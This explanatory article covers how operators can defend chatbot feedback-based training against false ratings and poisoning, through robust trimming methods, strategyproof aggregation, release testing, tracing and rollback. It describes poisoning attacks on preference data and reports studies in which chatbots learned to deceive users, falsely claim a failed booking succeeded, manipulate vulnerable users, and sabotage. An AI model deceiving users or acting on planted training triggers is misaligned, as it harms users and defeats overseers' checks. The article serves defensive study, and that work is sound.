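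weight = e^(−(K + 1 − rank) / τ)

The setting τ controls how gentle the reduction is. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The comparison with the highest impact had a weight of 0.09, one halfway down the top K had 0.30, and the last had almost 1.

With N comparisons in total, the gradient under Trim-K differs from that of plain DPO on honest data by at most:

(S + Kδ) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

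S is the total impact of the removed comparisons, and δ is the highest impact among those that remain. The expression (S + Kδ)/N accounts for the honest information that trimming discards, and Kδ/(N − K) accounts for the false labels that survive.

Suppose N is 1,000, K is 100, each removed comparison has an impact of 1.5 and the highest remaining impact is 0.5. The surviving false labels can shift the gradient by at most 0.06, compared with 0.15 if the company had trimmed nothing. But losing the information in the removed comparisons could shift it by up to 0.20, for a total of up to 0.26.

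The equivalent limit for plain DPO is S/N, which is never higher than the limit for Trim-K. The guarantee therefore caps the damage but doesn't show that trimming reduces it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rank the methods. Trimming may do much less harm in practice, because the remaining comparisons can contain much of the same information as those removed.

The guarantee extends to the finished model if training stays within a limited distance of its starting point and the loss curves upwards in every direction training can move. The two sets of weights can then differ by at most the gradient limit divided by the smallest curvature, so the guarantee is weak if the curvature is slight. The researchers therefore also tested regularisation, a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values and increases the curvature.

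| Method | Random flips | Flips with the highest impact | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with regularisation | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with regularisation | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with regularisation | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped the labels with the highest impact, because it then removed every false label. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than plain DPO. Only 42% of the flipped comparisons were in the top K, so Trim-K discarded about 28,000 honest comparisons and kept about 28,000 false ones. The share of false comparisons in the data fell only from 30% to 25%. Regularisation helped much more against this attack, and adding Trim-K to it reduced the divergence by only another 9%.

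### What trimming costs when the attack is small

On clean data, with no flipped labels, removing 30% of the comparisons produced a divergence of 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K. Regularised DPO without trimming produced 0.069. High-impact comparisons also seem unusually informative, since removing them in tests with regularisation on clean data changed the model more than removing the same number at random.

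Yang and colleagues varied the size of the targeted attack on three datasets, using 6,000 training comparisons from each. When the attacker flipped 20% of labels, regularised Trim-K ended up 20% to 50% closer to the clean model than plain DPO did. When the attacker flipped 5%, it ended up at least twice as far from the clean model as plain DPO. By this measure, at least, an operator who expects attackers to control less than 5% of labels has little reason to use regularised Trim-K.

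Choosing K is difficult too. The researchers fixed the attack at 20% and tried values of K from 0% to 32% of the data. They picked the best value by comparing the results with a clean model, which a company under attack wouldn't have. For Trim-K without regularisation, removing nothing worked best in eight of nine runs.

These experiments trained only the weights applied to features from a small, fixed text encoder. In the main dataset, 35,256 of the 160,000 comparisons had an impact of zero, probably because the encoder read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and answer combined. Trim-K can't rank comparisons by differences that the features don't capture.

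The guarantee doesn't cover training that changes a whole network, because the impacts change as the network trains. In a small neural network with 30% of labels flipped, regularised Trim-K still beat regularised DPO, scoring 0.115 against 0.141 (lower is better). Recalculating the impacts during training lowered Trim-K's score to 0.106.

### Raters who gain by misreporting

Trim-K doesn't model why people submit false labels. Economists look for strategyproof rules, under which no rater can gain by misreporting a preference. Replacing a mean with a median can be enough to make a rule strategyproof.

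Suppose five people say how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Four want 44, 48, 52 and 56, and the fifth wants 60. Each person is happier the closer the result is to the number they want.

| The fifth person reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (the truth) | 52 | 52 |
| 100 | 60 | 52 |
| 0 | 40 | 48 |

With the mean, the fifth person can get the result they want, 60, by reporting 100. With the median, exaggerating doesn't change the result, and reporting a number below 52 moves it further from 60.

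*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes standard preference training, which doesn't use a median, as an implicit voting rule that often amounts to the Borda count, so raters can gain by misreporting their preferences, as they can on leaderboards.

Methods designed for people who disagree can be vulnerable too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for two such methods, one of which looks for the answer with the highest total value to everyone. Suppose Ana cares only about practical advice and Ben only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on advice and 0 on warmth. If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If Ana pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes advice, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Ana's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75,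 and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, one dishonest person can destroy almost all of the group's benefit by claiming to care intensely about something that nobody really cares about. The harm is limited because the theory caps the strength of any preference. The worst case also requires everyone else to have weak preferences. In a group of 100, each honest person's preference is only 1/99 as strong as the cap allows, so one extreme claim can outweigh all the others. Lowering the cap would make this manipulation harder, but would also reduce the influence of people with strong, sincere preferences.

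### What full protection costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit. Suppose five people each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others, but all five like the same compromise nearly as much as their favourite. The compromise is worth almost 5 in total. By a classic voting theorem, a strategyproof rule that chooses among three or more options without using chance must always pick one particular person's favourite, which in this example is worth about 1 in total.

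Their own method allows a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results. It estimates each person's preferences separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable values within those margins. The most a person can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings they give, so four times as many ratings would halve it.

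If everyone is honest, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most roughly:

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

This leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the ratings cover the relevant answers. Here d is the number of features, k is the number of people and n is the number of ratings each person gives. Adding people reduces √(d/k), the loss from using a median instead of a mean, but increases k√(d/n), the loss from estimation errors. With ten times as many people, each would have to give 100 times as many ratings to keep the estimation term the same. A chatbot with millions of users who rarely rate anything has a large k and a small n, which makes the estimation term large.

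The √(d/k) term is also too small when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of people want a value of 50 and 40% want 0, the median stays at 50 and the mean at 30, however many people take part. The guarantee also assumes the company can adjust each feature independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them longer. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs rather than experiments.

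### Why exaggerating can always pay

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found that raters have an incentive to exaggerate their preferences when a company pools everyone's comparisons, as standard preference training does. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who scores A 0.85 above B picks A 70% of the time. If they answer as though the gap were twice as large, they pick A 85% of the time, and the trained model favours A more. However much they exaggerate, exaggerating more would work better.

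The proof has several conditions:

- The value of an answer to each person is a weighted sum of fixed features.
- People choose with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry formula describes.
- Each person supplies the same share of the labels on every question.
- The finished model faces the same mix of questions as the raters did.

The incentive to exaggerate disappears if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. Exaggerating may therefore just mean that a rater always votes for an answer they only slightly prefer.

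If everyone votes this way, the trained model behaves on average as if it followed a randomly chosen rater on each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this rule is strategyproof. A rater's report matters only if that rater is chosen, so no one gains by misreporting the answer they prefer.

However, the rule ignores how strongly people feel. If 90 people slightly prefer A but A would badly hurt the other 10, the rule still chooses A 90% of the time. In the worst case, it achieves almost none of the possible benefit, but it lost only a limited share of that benefit on four datasets of real choices, including one covering 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers.

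Strategyproof rules don't stop attackers who can do harm by reporting their real preferences. A firm that wants a chatbot to recommend its software library can open 200 accounts and truthfully report from each one that it prefers every answer that names the library. Fake accounts can also shift a median. In the example with five people, adding two fake accounts that report 100 would raise the median from 52 to 56, and adding six would raise it to 100.

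### What a live service may lack

| Method | What it needs | Why a live service may not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected DPO | A known error rate and errors unrelated to content | Attackers choose their targets |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | An upper limit on false labels, and fixed features | The number of fake accounts is unknown, and training usually changes the whole network |
| Median of each person's estimated preferences | Stable identities and many varied ratings per person | Most people rarely rate, and one person can open many accounts |
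| Following a random rater | Each person's influence fixed in advance | Frequent users rate more and choose their own topics |

An operator can estimate an upper limit on the number of false ratings from what an attack would cost, but a correct limit may still offer little protection on a narrow topic. In the earlier cost example, 200 accounts got about 100 false ratings into training. Trim-K could remove the top 100 of a million comparisons while losing almost no data, but those 100 might include none of the attacker's. The guarantee covers the gradient for the whole dataset, and a shift too small to notice in that gradient could still reverse a 7–3 preference between two software libraries.

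A company with few ratings per person could apply the median to groups of accounts instead. For example, it could assign accounts at random to 21 groups, train a small reward model on each group's ratings and use the median of the 21 scores. Ten fake accounts could then corrupt at most ten of the models, however many ratings they submitted. But each model would learn from only about a twenty-first of the data. On rarely discussed topics, which are the easiest to attack, most groups might have no ratings.

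## Checking a model before release and recovering from an attack

No training method reliably cancels out false ratings, so a company also has to check each finished model and be ready to withdraw it. Much of the work comes before training:

1. Hold new ratings back for a set time before using them.
2. Cap the total weight of any account, topic or day.
3. Train one copy of the model with the newest feedback and one without it, and compare their answers.
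4. Test the topics on which feedback surged.
5. Record which ratings went into which model.
6. Keep earlier models ready to run, and practise switching back to one.

### Holding ratings back and capping their weight

A delay before training gives the company time to find linked accounts and drop their ratings. Systems that learn continuously lack this protection. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so that it would misclassify them. Both groups relied on the system to keep learning from what they sent.

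The delay should start on the day each rating is submitted. If a company stops collecting ratings on a known date and starts training the next morning, an attacker can submit everything the night before. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its American, British and New Zealand partners warn of a similar attack on Wikipedia, in which someone edits pages shortly before a scheduled snapshot. They recommend freezing edits until reviewers have had time to check them.

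Daily caps limit the effect of a sudden flood of ratings. Suppose a topic normally gets 50 ratings a day and an attacker adds 3,000 on one day. Over 30 days, false ratings make up two thirds of the total. If no day can count for more than 100 ratings, their share falls to about 6%. But an attacker who submits 100 a day for the whole month keeps a two-thirds share, because the cap then reduces honest and false ratings by the same proportion every day.

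An attacker can get around a per-account cap by opening more accounts. A per-topic cap limits how much a flood of ratings on one topic can affect answers on related topics, but it doesn't change the balance of votes on the targeted topic. None of these caps should apply to the company's own alerts, since honest complaints also surge when something breaks.

### Comparing models with and without the newest feedback

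To find out what the newest ratings did, the company can train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with those ratings and one without. Training runs also differ by chance, so the company can train a third copy, again without the newest ratings. Comparing the two copies trained without them gives a rough idea of how much runs differ by chance.

Three full training runs may be too expensive. The company could instead compare two reward models, which are cheaper to train, and look for topics where their scores for the same answers differ most. A small chatbot is a weaker substitute for the real one, because even similar models can respond very differently to the same poisoned feedback.

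The two chatbots should answer the same prompts. A language model can then read both sets of answers and suggest how they differ, a method described in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). This can uncover changes that nobody thought to test for. Testers can also use the new feedback to decide what to check. *DCRM* (2025) found that models generally picked up differences between preferred and rejected answers in proportion to how common those differences were in the training data. If the newest ratings favour answers that mention a certain company, testers should check whether the new model mentions it more often.

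Researchers have also tried to predict such changes before training. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) took roughly a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of a training run. On one task, it predicted that a hidden behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, and the actual rate after training was 63.4%. Searches for suspicious keywords and meanings predicted 0%. A company could use a method like this as an early warning, but a low prediction wouldn't prove that a batch is safe.

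Honest feedback is supposed to change the model, so a difference between the two chatbots doesn't prove there was an attack. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the new answers are better.

Slow attacks are harder to notice. If each month's ratings make the chatbot 2 percentage points more likely to recommend a software library, each monthly comparison may look unremarkable, but the change after a year is 24 points. The company should therefore also compare each candidate with a much older model. For user feedback, the speed of a change is a poor guide to its cause, since attackers can be patient and a news story can change honest ratings overnight. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners do suggest judging by speed, with abrupt changes probably meaning an attack and gradual ones ordinary drift.

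### Why general benchmarks miss narrow changes

NIST distinguishes attacks that make a model worse at everything from attacks on a few chosen cases. Standard performance measures usually reveal the first kind, but NIST calls the second "notoriously challenging to defend against". Much of the difference arises because a few wrong answers barely change a benchmark score. If a benchmark has 10,000 questions and five concern the attacker's topic, getting all five wrong lowers the score by only 0.05 percentage points. Most benchmarks have no questions on any given obscure topic.

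Changes that affect only some users are also easy to miss. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama 3 chatbot with KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users with problems such as addiction or theft, and 2% rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with everyone else. Its scores on tests of flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's. In another version, it learned to distinguish the two groups by their favourite colour.

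Nobody in these simulations was trying to attack the chatbot, but an attacker could aim for the same result. Williams and colleagues point out that a test has to use conversations like those in the training data, which normally only the company has. The company should therefore draw its test questions from the prompts that people rated, especially on topics where the number of ratings, the share from new accounts or the balance of likes and dislikes has changed sharply. On a topic with few ratings, a few false votes can reverse a preference without causing a noticeable surge. Testers should therefore also include topics where manipulation would be profitable or do serious harm, such as product recommendations and security code, however few ratings they get.

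### How many answers to test

If a planted behaviour appears in a share p of answers, the number of independent answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of answers with the behaviour | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

About 150 answers are enough for testers to detect a behaviour that appears 2% of the time, provided they recognise it. If they notice only half the cases, they need about 300.

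The answers should come from many different questions. Suppose a topic has ten typical questions, and the planted behaviour appears in 20% of answers to one of them and never in answers to the other nine, which is 2% overall. Asking each question 15 times gives a 96% chance of seeing the behaviour. Asking one randomly chosen question 150 times gives only a 10% chance, because nine of the ten questions never produce it. If the behaviour needs a secret trigger that isn't in any of the questions, collecting more answers won't reveal it.

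A single example is enough evidence only for behaviour that a clean model would never show. If the old model already recommended a library in 30% of its answers, testers have to compare how often each model recommends it. At the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 360 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, and about 1,380 for a rise to 35%.

The company should decide in advance which results would block a release. Before OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it overruled the testers because its other evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test liked the model. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good. That policy would also help against an attack that improved the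 A/B results.

### Letting annotators overrule users

A company could have paid annotators check the answers that users liked and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tested this idea in 2024, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of human annotators. The abstract of their workshop paper, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, describes "external annotator feedback" vetoing users' feedback, but the experiments used no paid annotators or real users, so they are only indirect evidence about a human veto.

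The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. It backfired in a setting where the chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking tool always failed. Without a veto, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The veto stopped this lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Users still rated these conversations well, and the judge often let them through, even though it could see the failed booking and had been told that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

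The veto failed differently in the therapy setting. The judge recognised and removed most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned to give them, apparently because the remaining borderline answers were enough to teach it to. Adding general safety examples didn't prevent this, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did improve the chatbot's benchmark scores, which could have given a company false confidence.

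Human annotators might notice more than GPT-4o-mini did, but they would have trouble with some of these attacks. An annotator who sees one answer recommending a software library has no reason to remove it, because the harm comes from hundreds of similar ratings. Annotators with a veto can also discard honest complaints they don't understand. A veto is probably most useful for clearly harmful answers, with a separate check on what the model does instead after training. Screening the content of training data also has limits. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that harmful data passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production.

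### Testing the channel with planted ratings

A company can test its defences by attacking a closed copy of its feedback channel, without releasing any model trained on the resulting data. Staff replay a month of real ratings through the copy and mix in false ones from test accounts. Each false rating carries a label that the filters can't read, so staff can count how many get past each stage.

The next table gives made-up results for one topic, starting with 4,000 honest ratings and the 4,000 false ones from the earlier cost example.

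| Stage | False ratings left | Honest ratings left | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Account checks | 3,000 | 3,960 | 43% |
| Random 5% sample | 150 | 198 | 43% |
| Rating filters | 75 | 178 | 30% |

Sampling removed the most false ratings, but it removed honest ratings at the same rate, so the share of false ratings didn't change. The account checks and filters reduced that share. Sampling would look like the best defence if the table left out the column for honest ratings.

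The test needs enough planted ratings for many to reach the later stages. Here, 150 reached the filters and 75 passed, so the filters' true pass rate is probably within 8 percentage points of 50%. If only 20 had reached the filters, the margin would be about 22 points. Staff should also try several kinds of attack, including reworded prompts and accounts that mix honest and false ratings, since a filter that catches one kind may miss another.

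The company can then train a model on what survived and give it to the release testers, along with clean models, without saying which is which. Anthropic has run a small test of this kind for a different danger, sabotage by the model itself. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. The sabotage models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so a narrow change that appears on one topic could be much harder to find.

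### Finding the ratings behind a bad model

Once testers or users find a problem, the company has to know which ratings the model learned from. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a signed, append-only record of every change to the data, including data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A signature proves that nobody altered a rating after the company stored it, but not that the rating was honest. The centre and its partners also want companies to validate a model each time new user feedback goes into it.

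ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers this threat only partly. Its entry *Poison Training Data* includes changes to labels, but it describes attackers who tamper with the supply chain or first gain access to the system, and someone giving false ratings needs to do neither. The catalogue's advice still applies. According to a copy in PromptRiskDB's *Sanitize Training Data*, companies should clean data before training and keep doing so if the model continues to learn.

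Investigators can start by searching the records for ratings on the affected topic and the accounts linked to them. If that isn't enough, they can use training data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. NIST uses the term "poison forensics" for tracing an attack to its source in the training data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines one approach, which compares the direction in which each training example pushes the model with the direction associated with the harmful output. If the two match closely, the example may have helped cause that output.

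Attribution is worth trying because some bad examples do much more damage than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the harmful data made a model misbehave up to 60% of the time, while another selection of the same size made it misbehave only 20% of the time. But an influential rating may be honest, so investigators still need evidence about the account that submitted it before they call it an attack.

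### Rolling back or retraining

Changing the chatbot's standing instructions is often the quickest repair. OpenAI finished releasing its flattering model on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong and changed the instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

| Repair | Advantage | Weakness |
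|---|---|---|
| Change the standing instructions | Works within hours | The model still has the bad habit, which may reappear |
| Return to an earlier model | Removes everything the new model learned | Loses honest improvements, and the earlier model may contain older false ratings |
| Train further on clean data | Keeps most improvements | May leave the habit in place |
| Retrain without the suspect ratings | Removes the cause, if investigators found all of it | Slow and expensive |

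Further training is the least dependable of these. Some triggers that Sun and colleagues planted in a coding model survived four rounds of it, and NIST cites research in which hidden triggers survived additional safety training. A sensible order is to change the instructions, return to the last model that passes the targeted test, and then retrain without the suspect ratings. Meanwhile, the company should stop using new feedback on the affected topic.

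Replacing the chatbot doesn't repair other systems that learned from the same ratings. The company may also have to retrain its reward model, clear stored answers and discard any training data that the bad chatbot wrote. According to a talk abstract from a NIST (2026) event on AI incidents, containment becomes harder when other systems depend on the model. Customers who have built products on the new version may need time to switch, so the company should practise rollbacks in advance.

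The repaired model then has to pass the test that exposed the problem. If none of 150 answers shows the behaviour, it probably appears in less than 2% of answers to similar questions, but it may not be gone.

### Telling users

OpenAI explained its rollback publicly within days. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was changing how it collected and used ratings. It later admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little information.

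That incident was an accident, and most users could see the flattery. People affected by a deliberate attack might notice nothing, so they need to know which topics and dates were involved and what to check. The company can explain this without revealing how its filters work. Telling users quickly matters most for code, because a program that skips a security check stays vulnerable after the company has replaced the chatbot that wrote it.

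## Choosing how open a feedback channel should be

Most defences against false ratings also burden honest users, for example by requiring an account, imposing a delay or reducing their influence. Before choosing defences, an operator has to decide how open the channel should be. The operator can adjust four settings separately.

| Setting | What openness gains | What openness exposes |
|---|---|---|
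| Who may rate | More people, languages and kinds of question | Fake accounts and organised groups can get in |
| How much one rating counts | Newcomers and people with unusual needs can change the result | A few accounts can decide a thinly rated topic |
| How fast it takes effect | Bad answers get fixed sooner | An attack can succeed before anyone checks the accounts |
| How much the operator publishes | Outsiders can check the results and reuse the data | Attackers can plan, and conversations may identify users |

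Leaving a setting alone is also a choice, since preference training already acts as a voting rule, as An and Du point out.

Some restrictions offer much more protection relative to their drawbacks than others. Selvam and colleagues compared ways to make Community Notes harder to attack. Stricter identity checks exclude legitimate contributors, CAPTCHAs slow everyone down, and a higher threshold for publication delays good notes. The researchers preferred checking scores with randomly invited raters, because this still lets anyone rate.

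### The case for openness

*The future of open human feedback*, by Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, calls for an open ecosystem of feedback on AI, modelled on open-source software and citizen science. The French government has built something close to this, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Visitors don't need an account, but they must tick a box consenting to reuse of the data. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes. About 89% of its prompts were in French, compared with 1.5% in LMSYS Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations.

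Openness can also make developers less dependent on a few companies' data. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this benchmark is a fixed set of 500 items, not the live leaderboard. This makes the result weaker evidence about rankings, but the data still looks valuable to anyone training a model.

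An open channel doesn't necessarily represent the public, though. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that their site's visitors tend to be people already interested in AI. Schools also use the site heavily, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital skills programme. Because the site collects no demographic data, its operators can't correct for these biases. It also identifies visitors only by short-lived session codes, which would make it hard to tell a class assignment from a coordinated attack.

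### The case for restriction

The main argument for restricting a channel is that a modest number of bad raters can ruin an open one, as Truong and colleagues found in simulations of Community Notes. A company that pays its raters knows who they are, can train them and can ask several to judge the same answer.

But a small panel represents a narrow range of views. OpenAI used about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers for InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. A small panel is also easy to corrupt. If 40 people supply equal shares of the labels, two dishonest people control 5% of them, roughly the share that Rando and Tramèr needed to plant a trigger in a chatbot. The dishonest labellers would also have to get the trigger into the prompts.

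Paid raters can be careless or dishonest even without an outside attacker. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) examined two paid panels in which earlier researchers had identified 15% (19 of 123 people) and 19% (40 of 207) of raters as spammers.

It is also unclear how well professional raters' preferences match users', which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as an open question. It adds that outsiders can't check whether a company's models behave as its instructions to annotators intended, because companies keep this work private. Paid experts are therefore a good choice for judging whether code is secure or medical advice is correct, but a poor substitute for users for judging whether an answer helped.

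### Who gets excluded

The best evidence on the cost of requiring accounts comes from wikis, websites that their readers can edit. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that suddenly stopped accepting edits from people without accounts. These are their estimates for a typical wiki:

| Edits per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later undone by someone else | 44 | 10 | −77% |
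| Not undone | 617 | 409 | −34% |

The wikis lost about six acceptable edits for every bad one they avoided. Even people who already had accounts contributed less, perhaps because newcomers' edits had been prompting them to make their own. But on more than a third of the wikis, the number of acceptable edits did not fall.

This trade might still be worthwhile for a chatbot, because the share of bad edits fell from 6.7% to 2.4% and a false rating is harder to undo than a bad edit. However, an account requirement deters casual vandals much more than determined attackers. Suppose honest users favour one answer by 40 votes and an attacker has 30 false votes. If the requirement cut honest voting by 34%, the honest margin would shrink to about 26. An attacker willing to open 30 accounts would then win, whereas the same 30 votes would have lost without the requirement.

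Blocking people who hide their location has a similar drawback. Wikipedia tries to block edits made through Tor, a network that hides where users connect from, but thousands have got through. In *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, Tran, Champion and colleagues had coders judge samples of edits without seeing who had made them.

| Editor | Edits judged not damaging |
|---|---|
| Tor user | 70.1% |
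| Other user without an account | 72.1% |
| Account holder making a first edit | 64.6% |
| Account holder with earlier edits | 92.7% |

By this measure, Tor users were about as reliable as other newcomers. However, some used Tor to continue disputes over a page. Tran and colleagues found 30 violations of Wikipedia's limit on repeatedly undoing other people's edits among Tor users, compared with 13 in the three other groups combined. The sample includes only people who got past the block, so it may not represent everyone who would contribute if Wikipedia lifted it.

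A blog post by the Community Data Science Collective, a research group that includes some of the study's researchers, suggests accepting such edits but reviewing them before they appear. A chatbot company could similarly keep ratings from unverified accounts out of training but use them to decide which answers to review. Fifty complaints about one kind of answer, for example, could lead a reviewer to look at it. Fake complaints would then waste the reviewer's time without changing the model.

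Filters for unusual ratings can silence people with minority opinions. Fleisig and colleagues tested three standard methods on the two paid panels and found that they often removed sincere dissenters instead of spammers. The methods tend to treat spam as random, but most of the real spammers rated much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Filters based on agreement may miss a spammer who always picks the most popular answer, because that answer often matches other people's ratings.

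The filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. Removing more moved the average rating further from that of the genuine raters. On one panel, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. Since 15% to 19% of the raters were spammers, an operator would have to find most of them by other means, such as test questions or the time spent on each task. The evidence comes from only two small panels, and some of the spam labels may be wrong.

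No comparable measurement seems to exist for speakers of small languages, but a company could exclude all of them without noticing. If 1,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 raters write in Croatian and a filter removes them all, the company can still report that it kept 99% of its raters. It should therefore calculate exclusion rates separately for each language, and for new and unverified accounts.

### When a campaign is legitimate

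Filters can also exclude people who have organised for a good reason. Researchers call it algorithmic collective action when users coordinate their data to steer a system. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) presents it as a promising form of grassroots action. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) cites #DeclineNow, a campaign by DoorDash delivery drivers, as one inspiration for this research.

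A platform can't tell from the technique alone whether a campaign is legitimate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that added one agreed song to randomly chosen playlists in a recommender's training data. The system then recommended the song more often, with little effect on its other recommendations. The work presents this as a way for fans to help lesser-known artists, but a record company could do the same with fake listeners.

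A disability group might ask its members to report a chatbot's wrong answers about wheelchair access. A political party might ask supporters to downvote answers that criticise it, and a company might pay people to approve answers that recommend its product.

| Possible test | Disability group | Political party | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the raters real people? | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Do they believe their ratings? | Yes | Many do | Some may |
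| Is the campaign public? | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| Does payment depend on the rating? | No | No | Yes |
| Do the ratings concern the quality of the answer? | Yes | Often not | Often not |

Requiring real people would exclude fake accounts but might allow all three campaigns. Requiring sincerity would hardly be more useful, because an operator can't observe it and many party supporters sincerely dislike the criticism. Disclosure helps an operator investigate, but it doesn't make a campaign's ratings more accurate.

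Payment is a better test if the operator checks what raters are paid for. Professional annotators are also paid, but they should earn the same whichever answer they choose. The company in this example pays only for approval, so the operator can't learn anything about the answers from its raters' votes. An operator can reasonably exclude those votes even if every rater is a real customer.

Relevance best separates the disability group from the party, but applying it requires judging the answers themselves. The party's supporters might be right that a particular criticism is false, so the operator should investigate complaints about facts rather than count them as votes. One correct report that a station has no lift is enough reason to fix an answer that says it has one, while even 50,000 downvotes shouldn't change an accurate criticism of the party.

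When a complaint concerns tone or fairness and has no factual answer, the operator could ask randomly chosen users. If 5,000 of a service's million users are campaigners, a random sample of 1,000 would include about five of them. But the sample would also include few members of the disability group, who may be the only people who notice that an answer is demeaning. On questions that mainly affect one group, the operator should therefore invite more of its members and say publicly that it has done so. The operator still has to use its own judgment whatever method it chooses, and nobody seems to have tested criteria like these on a live channel.

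Accepting every campaign and hoping they balance out would be risky. In experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), two groups each had a success rate of almost 100% alone, but their rates could fall to nearly 25% when other groups acted at the same time. The outcome may depend on how the campaigns interact rather than on how many people support each one. Defences also hinder campaigns for good and bad causes alike. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* cites evidence that differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect a model, can make collective action less successful.

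### Publishing the votes and the method

Researchers have already used published votes to find problems that a leaderboard's users couldn't see. Singh and colleagues combined public records, data from Arena and answers they had collected from the site, covering about 2 million comparisons. They found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They also counted 27 private Meta models in the period before Llama 4's release. Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result. Open data matters in such a dispute because other people can check the numbers.

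Singh and colleagues couldn't investigate vote rigging in the same audit because Arena had removed suspicious votes before publishing the data. They explain that they would have needed the original records. An operator that wants outsiders to check its fraud filters therefore has to show them the votes they removed.

Arena now releases only a fraction of its data, but says this still lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Whether it does depends on the size of the fraction. If a model has 20,000 votes and Arena publishes a random tenth of them, an outsider's estimate of the model's score would have a standard error of about 8 points, compared with 2.5 for the full data. The outsider could catch a large error but could not check a lead of 3 points.

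Publishing code and ratings also helps attackers. X releases both for Community Notes, so an attacker can spend at most $20 to prepare the notes' text for a model that predicts ratings, according to Selvam and colleagues. They see no way to raise this cost much without making the programme less transparent. But they also used the open data to find the weakness and design a defence that X adopted. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they may be inclined to favour its open approach, but the defence is a concrete benefit of that openness.

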